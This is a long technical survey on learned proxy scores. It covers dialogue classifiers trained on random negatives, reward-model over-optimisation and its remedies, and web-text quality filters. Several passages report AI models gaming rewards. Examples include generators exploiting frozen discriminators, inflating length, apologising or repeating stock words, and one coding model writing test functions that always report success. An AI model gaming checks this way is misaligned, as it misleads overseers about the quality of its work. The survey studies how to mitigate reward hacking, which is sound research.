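One experiment by Sai and colleagues comes closer to testing fluency. They damaged good replies in various ways and counted how many the classifiers still rated as good. All four classifiers had been trained with random negatives. RUBER is a smaller version of RUBER-Large, and BERT+DNN is a small network on top of BERT's representations.

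| Reply | DEB | RUBER-Large | RUBER | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.9% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Words shuffled | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| Words in reverse order | 60.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Nouns only | 60.1% | 27.9% | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Most shuffled replies still passed. RUBER accepted 72.3 per cent of them, hardly fewer than the 77.5 per cent of intact replies it accepted. This is surprising because RUBER, RUBER-Large and DEB all process words in order, unlike the averaging classifier of the 2021 study. A possible explanation is that the training replies under both labels were written by people, so word order was little help in predicting the label and a classifier gained little by learning normal word order.

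A steering target like this does little to stop a generator from producing broken grammar. Harder negatives would not necessarily help, because Sai and colleagues had annotators check that the adversarial replies were grammatical too. The negatives that Gupta and colleagues generated are more promising, since some of them contain garbled phrases and repetition. But Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce poor grammar, using a language model's score to keep the most fluent of several candidates. They did not repeat the scrambling test.

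Sai and colleagues did not include a classifier trained on human ratings, so their results cannot show that human labels would have protected better. If the rated texts were all grammatical, as most human-written questions are, a classifier trained on those ratings would not have learned much about word order either.

### How often the label is wrong

Three of these teams had people check some of the negatives. The following table adds the estimate for Stack Exchange.

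| Negatives | Checked by | Share judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about similar posts | *Learning to Ask Good Questions* | about 21% |
| Random replies | Sai and colleagues | 5% |
| Random replies | Gupta and colleagues | 1.0% |
| Replies retrieved by word overlap | Gupta and colleagues | 2.0% |
| Keyword method | Gupta and colleagues | 0.8% |
| Mask-and-fill | Gupta and colleagues | 0.6% |
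| Mask-and-fill | Lee and colleagues | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | Lee and colleagues | 4.2% |
| Human-written | Gupta and colleagues | 0.4% |
| Human-written | Lee and colleagues | 1.4% |

Each check of dialogue replies covered about 500 examples per method, so the smallest figures represent only two or three replies. Lee and colleagues' judges accepted four times as many mask-and-fill replies as Gupta and colleagues' judges did. The judges clearly differed in strictness, so only comparisons within one study are informative. Even the difference between random and retrieved replies, 5 versus 10 out of 500, could be due to chance.

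The rates for random replies are low partly because Sai and colleagues left out short replies that would suit any conversation. This filter would remove a forum question such as "Which version are you running?" Without it, the rate among random Ubuntu pairs could well be above 5 per cent.

If the false negatives resemble the true pairs, a false-negative rate of 5 per cent caps the density ratio at 20 (a logit of 3.0), and a rate of 21 per cent caps it at about 4.8 (a logit of 1.6). Choosing negatives from similar contexts makes them harder to distinguish from true pairs, but it can also compress the scores of the best questions.

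A few wrong labels seem to do little harm when the negatives are otherwise informative. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-3's replies had the highest rate of wrong labels, yet they gave the best results of any automatic method. But when GPT-3 got no examples in its prompt, it wrote suitable replies more often, and the proportion of good replies ranked first fell from 92.8 to 84.1 per cent on the adversarial test and from 85.9 to 79.9 per cent on the random one. Lee and colleagues blame false negatives for this, though the replies may have become worse in other ways too. None of these studies measured how false negatives affect the fluency of a steered generator.

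### Negatives close to the generator's own output

A steering classifier has to score model-written text, and its performance on human-written replies is a poor guide to how well it will do this. BERT+DNN told good replies from random ones 74.7 per cent of the time. But when Sai and colleagues had people rate the replies of five chatbots, its scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.02, while DEB's correlated at 0.44. The raters considered both fluency and coherence but gave a single score, so the result does not show how well either classifier detected poor fluency.

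Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,500 ratings, mostly of replies written by models. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings when it was trained on random negatives, 0.34 with mask-and-fill negatives, 0.35 with human-written negatives and 0.38 with negatives from the keyword method. Training on human-written negatives had worked best when the test negatives were also written by people, but it no longer did when the replies came from models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imitate the mistakes models make. The small gap between 0.35 and 0.38 could be due to chance, and the ratings measured how sensible or how good a reply was, not its fluency alone.

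It matters more that the negatives resemble the generator's output once the generator starts optimising against the score, because its output then changes. Generative Adversarial Distillation, a method from November 2025, trains a student model on a discriminator's score, as the system of Ma and colleagues does. In one comparison, a frozen discriminator failed after about 300 training steps because the student had learned to exploit it, and the student's answers grew to up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator that kept training on the student's latest answers remained stable.

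Both discriminators learned from generated negatives, so such negatives are evidently not enough by themselves. As the student changes, a frozen discriminator keeps penalising the student's old faults and may reward new ones. The reported symptom was excessive length, which is different from poor fluency because a rambling answer can still be grammatical. Length also grew in the other experiments with fixed classifiers. Steering made the Amazon questions of Majumder and colleagues about twice as long, and Rao found that her fixed utility model led to longer questions on Stack Exchange.

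Using only the latest answers may not be the best choice either. In their September 2026 work on persistent negatives, Ma and colleagues trained the discriminator on a mixture of the student's current and earlier answers, which improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 points. A plausible reason is that the older answers keep training the discriminator to detect faults that the student has stopped making but could return to. The gain is in overall performance, so it doesn't show whether fluency improved.

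Difficulty can also matter for generated negatives. A February 2026 study of reasoning models found that plausible negatives, wrong solutions that look convincing, worked better than naive ones. When a reasoning task has a checkable answer, even a very hard negative can be labeled correctly. Usefulness can't be checked this way, and the more plausible a negative question is, the more likely it is to actually be a good question, as the Stack Exchange data show.

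Neither classifier in the 2021 study was trained on BART's output, and both stayed fixed while PPLM used their gradients to steer generation. The difference between their training data and BART's output therefore cannot by itself explain why fluency fell on only one dataset.

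## Over-optimisation of reward models with human and synthetic labels

If Majumder and colleagues were right about Ubuntu, a classifier trained on human labels should make a safer steering target. Research on reward models is a harder test of this idea. Many reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and developers then train a chatbot to maximise the reward model's scores. Often the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Human labels evidently do not prevent over-optimisation, though they might delay it or make it milder.

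In the standard procedure that Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the generator writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, and a person picks the better one. The reward model learns a score r that predicts these choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. With unlimited data, the difference between two scores would equal the log odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Unlike a score learned from random pairs, such a score does not favour unusual text. The labels are also for text that the generator wrote, whereas the Amazon raters in the 2021 study saw only shoppers' questions. In both respects, preference reward models are trained on better labels than the usefulness classifiers were.

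### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies it to reward models and distinguishes four forms, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

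Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the score, because selecting the highest-scoring texts favours those overrated by chance. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches texts unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model trained only on short answers, where the longer ones were better, may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. In causal Goodhart, the score relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that actively manipulates the score, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

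A small example shows how much damage random error can do. Suppose that the usefulness of a generator's questions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score adds an independent normal error of the same size. The expected usefulness of a question is then

score × Var(usefulness) / (Var(usefulness) + Var(error))

which is half its score. The table shows what happens if the software writes n questions and keeps the one with the highest score.

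| Candidates n | KL divergence | Average score of the chosen question | Its average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates usefulness by a factor of two, but usefulness still rises with every increase in n. Independent normal errors therefore make optimisation less efficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the general formula and attribute the declines in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

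### How far best-of-n moves a generator

The KL divergences in the table come from a formula that holds for any score without ties:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation uses u, the share of the generator's output that scores lower than a given text. For ordinary output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n candidates, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen texts, which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

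The result depends only on n, so a poor classifier moves the generator exactly as far as a good one. The distance grows slowly with n. Picking the best of ten passages, as PPLM does in its ranking step, gives a distance of about 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and picking the best of 60,000 gives only 10. Such short distances may be one reason ranking alone did not harm fluency in the PPLM sentiment experiment.

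How accurate must a score be to withstand a given amount of selection? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that gives an answer for the worst case. Rescale the proxy and the true quality so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the original output, and let r be their correlation there. After optimisation has raised the average proxy score to s, the gain in true quality is at least

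r·s − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − s²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that grows faster than KL divergence when some texts become much more common. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement when the correlation is above 0.21 at n = 2, above 0.67 at n = 10, and above 0.93 at n = 100.

In the example above, the correlation is 0.71, so the guarantee holds only up to about a dozen candidates. Usefulness kept rising up to 1,000 only because the errors were independent of everything else. The bound also allows for errors concentrated where the score is highest, and a reward model may well have some of those. It shows why labels and optimisation pressure are hard to separate as causes, since how strongly a generator optimises a score can determine whether a mediocre score is safe or an excellent one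 fails.

### True reward against distance moved

Tracing the whole course of over-optimisation requires quality judgements for huge numbers of outputs, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on following instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

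With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further movement reduces it. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If R peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats, the gain is gone at 8 nats, because doubling d quadruples the divergence. For reinforcement learning, R returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

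Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the generator could move further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies hardly beat chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, since the gold model was the standard of quality and never contradicted itself. Over-optimisation happened anyway, so it does not require wrong labels. A proxy trained on a finite set of correct labels still makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, and optimisation selects for them. The design leaves out any mismatch between what people want and what they choose when they label answers. The team also did not examine fluency separately. They list GeDi-style steering among the forms of optimisation that still need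 testing, so the curves should not be read as a prediction for PPLM.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same curve as the gold score under reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

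### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the generator in the region where the reward model is reliable, can fail completely. They write the proxy score as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and show that whether the penalty fails depends on how common extremely large errors are. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

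Suppose a generator can raise its average score by 10 points by writing texts that the reward model scores far too high. Such texts would have to make up 1 per cent of its output if the error in each score were 1,000 points, but only one in 100,000 if it were a million. The table gives the approximate KL divergence for each change, for an invented heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of an error above t is 1/t² and a light-tailed one in which it is e^−t.

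| Error exploited | Share of output | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in score stays the same, because the generator can write exactly as before almost all of the time and only occasionally produce something absurd with an enormous score. Its average score can rise without limit while true quality stays where it started. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty does raise true quality, and by any amount if quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues add that, in practice, the errors are probably not independent of quality.

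They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Current reward models may therefore have light-tailed errors, although the tests measured total scores, not errors.

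A reward with an upper limit avoids the problem of heavy tails. The classifier's log probability in the steering formula cannot exceed 0. PPLM comes close to following the logit, which generally has no upper limit, but the 2021 classifiers average fixed word scores, so a question's logit cannot exceed the score of the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary. If the classifiers worked as Majumder and colleagues describe, heavy tails are unlikely to have caused the fluency loss on Ubuntu.

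### Human and simulated preferences compared

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) directly compared label sources in *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed for methods that learn from preferences. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Three sources labelled these pairs: crowd workers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from different language models and prompts, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. The researchers reversed a quarter of the pool's labels to imitate human inconsistency. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it.

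The table shows how much each source's labels varied, measured as the average error of one label against the majority of three others. The last column shows how often people preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning to those from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Before this training, the figure was 44 per cent.

| Source of labels | Variability | Over-optimisation seen | Preferred by people |
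|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversed labels | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

Over-optimisation therefore occurred with human labels but not with the most consistent synthetic labels. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels are part of the cause, because they produce a worse reward model. When they varied the simulated pool, over-optimisation was strongest with both the reversed labels and the 13 annotators, and it also seemed to occur with the reversed labels alone.

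The absence of a decline under GPT-4 labels is limited evidence that these labels prevent over-optimisation. People judged the models trained on human labels, and GPT-4 judged the models trained on its own. If GPT-4 consistently overrates some feature, the reward model learns to overrate it, the generator produces more of it, and GPT-4 rates the output highly. People judged the GPT-4-trained model at only one point in its training, so nobody knows whether they would have seen a decline later. At that point, they liked it less than the model trained on human labels, by about two standard errors. Consistent labels may also have delayed the decline beyond the range of the experiment rather than prevented it, since Gao and colleagues saw a decline with perfectly consistent labels.

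These results do not fit the 2021 study well. If label noise makes a classifier easier to exploit, the noisy usefulness ratings on Amazon should have had that effect, yet fluency held up there. Random pairing follows a fixed rule and involves no disagreement between annotators, so a classifier trained on it should have been harder to exploit. However, consistent labels can still describe the wrong property. GPT-4 judged which answer was better, whereas random pairing records only whether a question belongs to a conversation. AlpacaFarm shows that using human labels does not by itself prevent over-optimisation, but it does not show that labels made without any judgement are just as good.

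Choosing the best of 16 answers also increased length, from an average of 278 characters for the fine-tuned model to 570. Both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, so a reward model could learn this preference from either.

### Longer training on human preferences

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) optimised harder against two reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. One was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations of counselling replies, the other on people's preferences between short stories. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against each for 200 steps and tested it on separate benchmarks during training.

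In both cases the reward model's score rose throughout, while the benchmark score rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for creative writing. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", though almost none had at the start. Nearly all of the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, and an annotator comparing two replies would have little reason to object to it. It becomes a fault only when repeated across many conversations, which pairwise labels cannot capture.

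One of the counselling benchmark's five parts rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates, which is close to what fluency means here. Between the peak and the end of training, this score fell from 3.29 to 2.52, by far the largest decline of the five, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. Optimising for long enough against a reward model trained on expert human judgement can therefore make text less natural. This weakens the inference that sampled negatives caused the Ubuntu result, because a similar loss can occur without them. However, language models scored these benchmarks, so the figures are not human ratings.

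*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to any answer containing an apology. The generator apologised more and more until training collapsed. The account does not identify the source of the labels. The reward model may have learned this preference from refusals. People may prefer a polite refusal to a dangerous answer, and polite refusals often begin with an apology. The apology would then predict a good label without being what made the answer good, as in causal Goodhart. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of over-optimised answers that open with "I'm sorry" and are too cautious, and of others that are just too long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, also lists repetition and exaggerated style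 among the usual symptoms.

A model can exploit a reward even when it is based on text written by people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticise answers and rewarded for covering the points in human critiques. It began to produce far too many criticisms, because each extra one might match a human point. The researchers switched to a measure that also took superfluous points into account, but late in training the model repeated identical criticisms. In both cases the human critiques were good, and the fault lay in the formula that compared the model's critiques with them.

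### Usefulness measured by outcome

Another approach is to count a clarification question as useful if the reply helps with a later task, for example if volunteers who have read the reply fix more driver problems. The reward could be the success rate with the reply minus the success rate without it. This would require neither usefulness ratings nor sampled negatives, and a common question such as "Which version are you running?" would be rewarded whenever the version mattered. Rao and Daumé's system used a similar idea in scoring each question together with a hypothetical answer, but it involved no later task.

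Baldo and colleagues note that rewards a program can check, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems, allow much longer optimisation than preference models do. But a check is also a proxy, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a grader that a model could trick. Under the system prompt that matched training, 49.8 per cent of the responses contained a wrong solution together with a test function that always reported success.

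Clarification questions would be harder to check than code, because someone has to answer them during training. A language model could answer them, but the generator might then learn to ask questions that only a simulated user can answer. In a related experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a language model played the patient for up to four exchanges, and benchmark scores again rose and then fell. The reward still came from the preference model, so the experiment tested longer conversations but not rewards based on outcomes.

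An outcome reward would also do little for fluency. A garbled question gets the full reward if the reader works out what it means and replies helpfully. Fluency would depend on the generator's existing tendencies or on a separate term in the reward.

### Limiting the pressure

The simplest remedies are to stop optimising earlier or to add a KL penalty, which holds the generator closer to its original output but does not correct wrong labels. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original generator, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the coding experiment of *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a stronger penalty suppressed cheating but also prevented nearly all of the useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points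 of the untrained model's.

Pessimism is more selective. It lowers the score of answers that look unfamiliar, on the assumption that the reward model is least reliable there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers. The prediction is poor for unusual answers, and the squared error serves as a penalty:

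adjusted score = score − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

They tested this with best-of-n on three sets of reasoning problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network was trained only on answers to problems in the style of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
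|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and part of it elsewhere. On the two less familiar sets, choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than using the reward model at all. The reward model's score was evidently unreliable on those sets, and the penalty helped by outweighing it.

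Applied to clarification questions, such a penalty would counteract the pull towards unusual text that random pairing creates. It would probably protect fluency, since garbled questions are unusual. But it would also favour stock questions, and with a large λ the generator might ask every user the same one, such as which version they are running. Yu and colleagues measured correct answers, so their results do not show how much fluency the method would preserve.

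### Finding scores that should not be trusted

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. The generator gets full reward only where the models agree, for example because only the lowest score counts. In the earlier work that Ono and colleagues summarise, ensembles reduced over-optimisation in set-ups like that of Gao and colleagues, but generators still exploited features that all members overrated. Ensembles thus help with errors that arise by chance in training, but if the labels themselves favour apologies, every member will learn to do the same.

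On Ubuntu, this limitation could help explain what the classifier has learned. Several linear classifiers, each trained on a fresh set of random pairs, would disagree if they had learned only sampling noise, but would agree if they had all learned to reward questions for being rare elsewhere on the forum. The amount of disagreement would therefore show which explanation applied. An ensemble would protect the generator only if the cause was sampling noise.

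Ono and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs only one reward model. In the type of reinforcement learning they use, the generator writes several answers to a prompt. Those that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. An answer near the average may end up on the wrong side through a small error in the reward model. The method calculates how far the weights of the model's last layer would have to move to put the answer on the other side:

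Δ = |score − group average| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and h̄ is the average representation for the group. The method multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. With ε = 0.02, an answer with Δ = 0.05 keeps 60 per cent of its influence, and one with Δ = 0.2 keeps 90 per cent. In tests on summaries and on AlpacaFarm's instructions, judged by a gold reward model, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of ensembles and other methods. Like an ensemble, it corrects for unstable scores, but it misses mistakes shared by all the labels, because these produce stable scores with a large Δ.

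### Changing the reward during training

The remaining remedies update the reward as the generator changes, whereas the discriminator in the distillation experiments was frozen. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold score should rise by β·d·log k, provided the constants stay the same from round to round. This requires fresh labels for the generator's latest output, which are expensive when people have to provide them.

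Huang and colleagues avoid that problem by feeding the generator's internal states into the reward model and updating a small part of it after every step. With a Llama 3 generator, this raised the length-corrected win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. The reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences in a test set also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. But the update uses no new labels. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the new good and bad examples. This can help the reward model keep up with a changing generator, but if it already overrates apologies, an apologetic answer is likely to become the next good example.

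Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the labels directly by adding some 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair contained a counselling reply that showed faults they had discovered and a high-scoring reply with none of them. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one, at 78.6 against 78.5 per cent. Optimising against it produced the same rise and fall in benchmark scores, and most of the faults were new. Better data might have helped more, since the extra pairs did not come from fresh human comparisons and the old reward model had helped to choose the good replies. Still, correcting the known errors in a training set evidently leaves others that optimisation can exploit.

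Their preferred remedy adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and describes at most one new habit in words. A second language model checks every answer for the habits on the current list. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits that the answer shows)

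A habit is removed from the list when it stops appearing. With these penalties, the final score on the counselling benchmark was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them, and the final score on the creative-writing benchmark was 60.5, compared with 54.8. Late in training, the rating for natural, unformulaic replies averaged 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the scores in the method's favour, but another judge found a similar advantage.

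The penalties use a language model's judgements to address what training on the human labels missed. They do not change the optimisation pressure, but they allow training to continue for longer. The method cannot prevent a fault before it appears, because the model that proposes penalties needs several answers that contain the fault. Replies beginning with "Okay" also became more common with the method, until a penalty that explicitly covered them was added.

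## Learned proxies in production: web-text filters and user feedback

Developers of large language models use learned proxies on a far larger scale than the experiments discussed so far. Many select training text with a classifier trained on sampled negatives, and later train the model on rewards, some of which come from users' reactions. Nobody designed either practice to test the suspicion about the Ubuntu classifier, and the published results contain almost nothing about fluency. But they show what each kind of proxy selects when a developer relies on it.

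### How web filters get their labels

Much of language models' training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of them badly formatted or uninformative. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish documents in a trusted collection from random Common Crawl pages. The collection included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit. The random pages were sampled negatives, so any good ones among them were false negatives.

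The classifier gave every page a score between 0 and 1. The software then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was above 1 − score. The chance of keeping a page was therefore

(2 − score)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9. A page with a score of 1 was certain to stay. The chance of staying was 42 per cent for a page with a score of 0.9, 2.6 per cent for a score of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for a score of 0. The random draw let in a few pages that looked nothing like the trusted collection.

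DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 benchmark for training data, uses much the same recipe. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the positives are model-written answers to instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negatives are random web pages. The classifier, fastText, has the same simple design as the usefulness classifiers of Majumder and colleagues. Trusted text and random web pages differ in vocabulary, unlike the true and mismatched pairs on Ubuntu, so even a linear classifier can separate them well.

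Some developers now also use the score to decide how often to repeat a page. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dropping the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages within each topic and repeating the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into twenty tiers and repeating the higher tiers more often. With the same repetition schedule, the Beam developers' own classifier made training 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's classifier did.

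A filter only selects from existing pages, so it cannot produce garbled sentences the way PPLM can. It can still change the distribution of the training text substantially. Keeping the top fraction k of pages multiplies the probability of each kept page by 1/k, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/k) from the original distribution. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives 4.6 nats, about the same as picking the best of 270 candidates.

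### Ever stricter filtering

If the score measured quality, a stricter filter should produce better training text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with GPT-3's keep-or-discard rule and a fastText classifier trained to distinguish an open imitation of WebText from unfiltered Common Crawl. The filters used six values of α, from 1 to 8, and discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of the documents. Even the strictest was milder than GPT-3's filter, which had discarded about 98.7 per cent of its data. Gao kept every training set at 40 gigabytes by feeding more raw pages into the stricter filters, so a shortage of text cannot explain the results.

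Gao trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose with moderate filtering and fell again as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed this curve. The strictest filter gave the best model on almost none of the tasks. The error bars cover only the sampling of test questions, so variation between training runs could account for some of the smaller differences.

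Gao proposes that strict filtering keeps documents that superficially resemble the trusted text, an example of Goodhart's law. To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from WebText-like pages and used it to measure how book-like each filtered set was. Gao expected a filter that selected quality to make the sets more book-like, since poor web text looks nothing like a book. Instead, the measure stayed level until the filter had discarded about 60 per cent of the documents, then dropped sharply. A similar test with abstracts of medical papers showed an earlier drop.

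This is evidence that the filter selected for resemblance, but the test is biased towards that result. The second classifier separates books from WebText-like pages, so any filter that raises the share of WebText-like pages lowers the book score, even if it discards no books.

### Quality or resemblance

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), first titled "The Data-Quality Illusion", measured resemblance in another way. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained classifiers to tell various trusted sets from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction k of the corpus. They tested the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well they predicted the text of the trusted set.

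Accuracy on the science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. Prediction of the trusted text improved at first and then got worse, except when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set. With two of the sets, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting trusted text than no filter did. The filtered pages had become less like the collection that was supposed to define quality, even as accuracy improved.

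The density ratio explains this. Suppose a trusted set is half encyclopedia articles, which make up 10 per cent of the web, and half answers to questions, which make up 1 per cent. The density ratios are 5 for the articles and 50 for the answers. A filter that keeps the top 11 per cent of pages by this ratio keeps both kinds. One that keeps only the top 1 per cent keeps just the answers, so the model is trained on no encyclopedia articles, even though they make up half of the trusted set.

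Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided one trusted set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models predicted the highest-scoring group better and the lowest-scoring group much worse. The high-scoring groups were also more similar to the science questions, which explains why accuracy rose. Models trained with an alternative method, designed to reproduce the trusted set's distribution, predicted one such set better but were less accurate on the questions.

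The researchers also argued that filtered text can be better for training than the trusted set. They used a small trusted set to select the top 20 per cent of the web corpus, and treated that selection as a new, much larger trusted set. A model trained on this new set answered 50.1 per cent of the questions correctly. They then trained a second classifier with the new set as its positives, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of text by that classifier's scores reached 53.8 per cent. But the larger "trusted" set was itself filtered web text, and the second selection was much stricter, so the result doesn't show that filtered text would beat an equally large collection that people had chosen carefully.

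They also proposed a test of whether the score orders text by quality. Cleaner text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it might predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents, but not for groups of pages ordered by the classifier's score. By this test, pages with average scores were better training text than either the bottom 30 per cent or the top 5 per cent.

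The classifier had learned to use length as a shortcut. Documents in OpenOrca, one of the trusted sets, are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter negatives. A replica of GPT-3's filter built for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) favored longer texts instead. Among opinion pieces from school newspapers, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points. The same training method can therefore favor short or long texts, depending on which texts are used as positive and negative examples.

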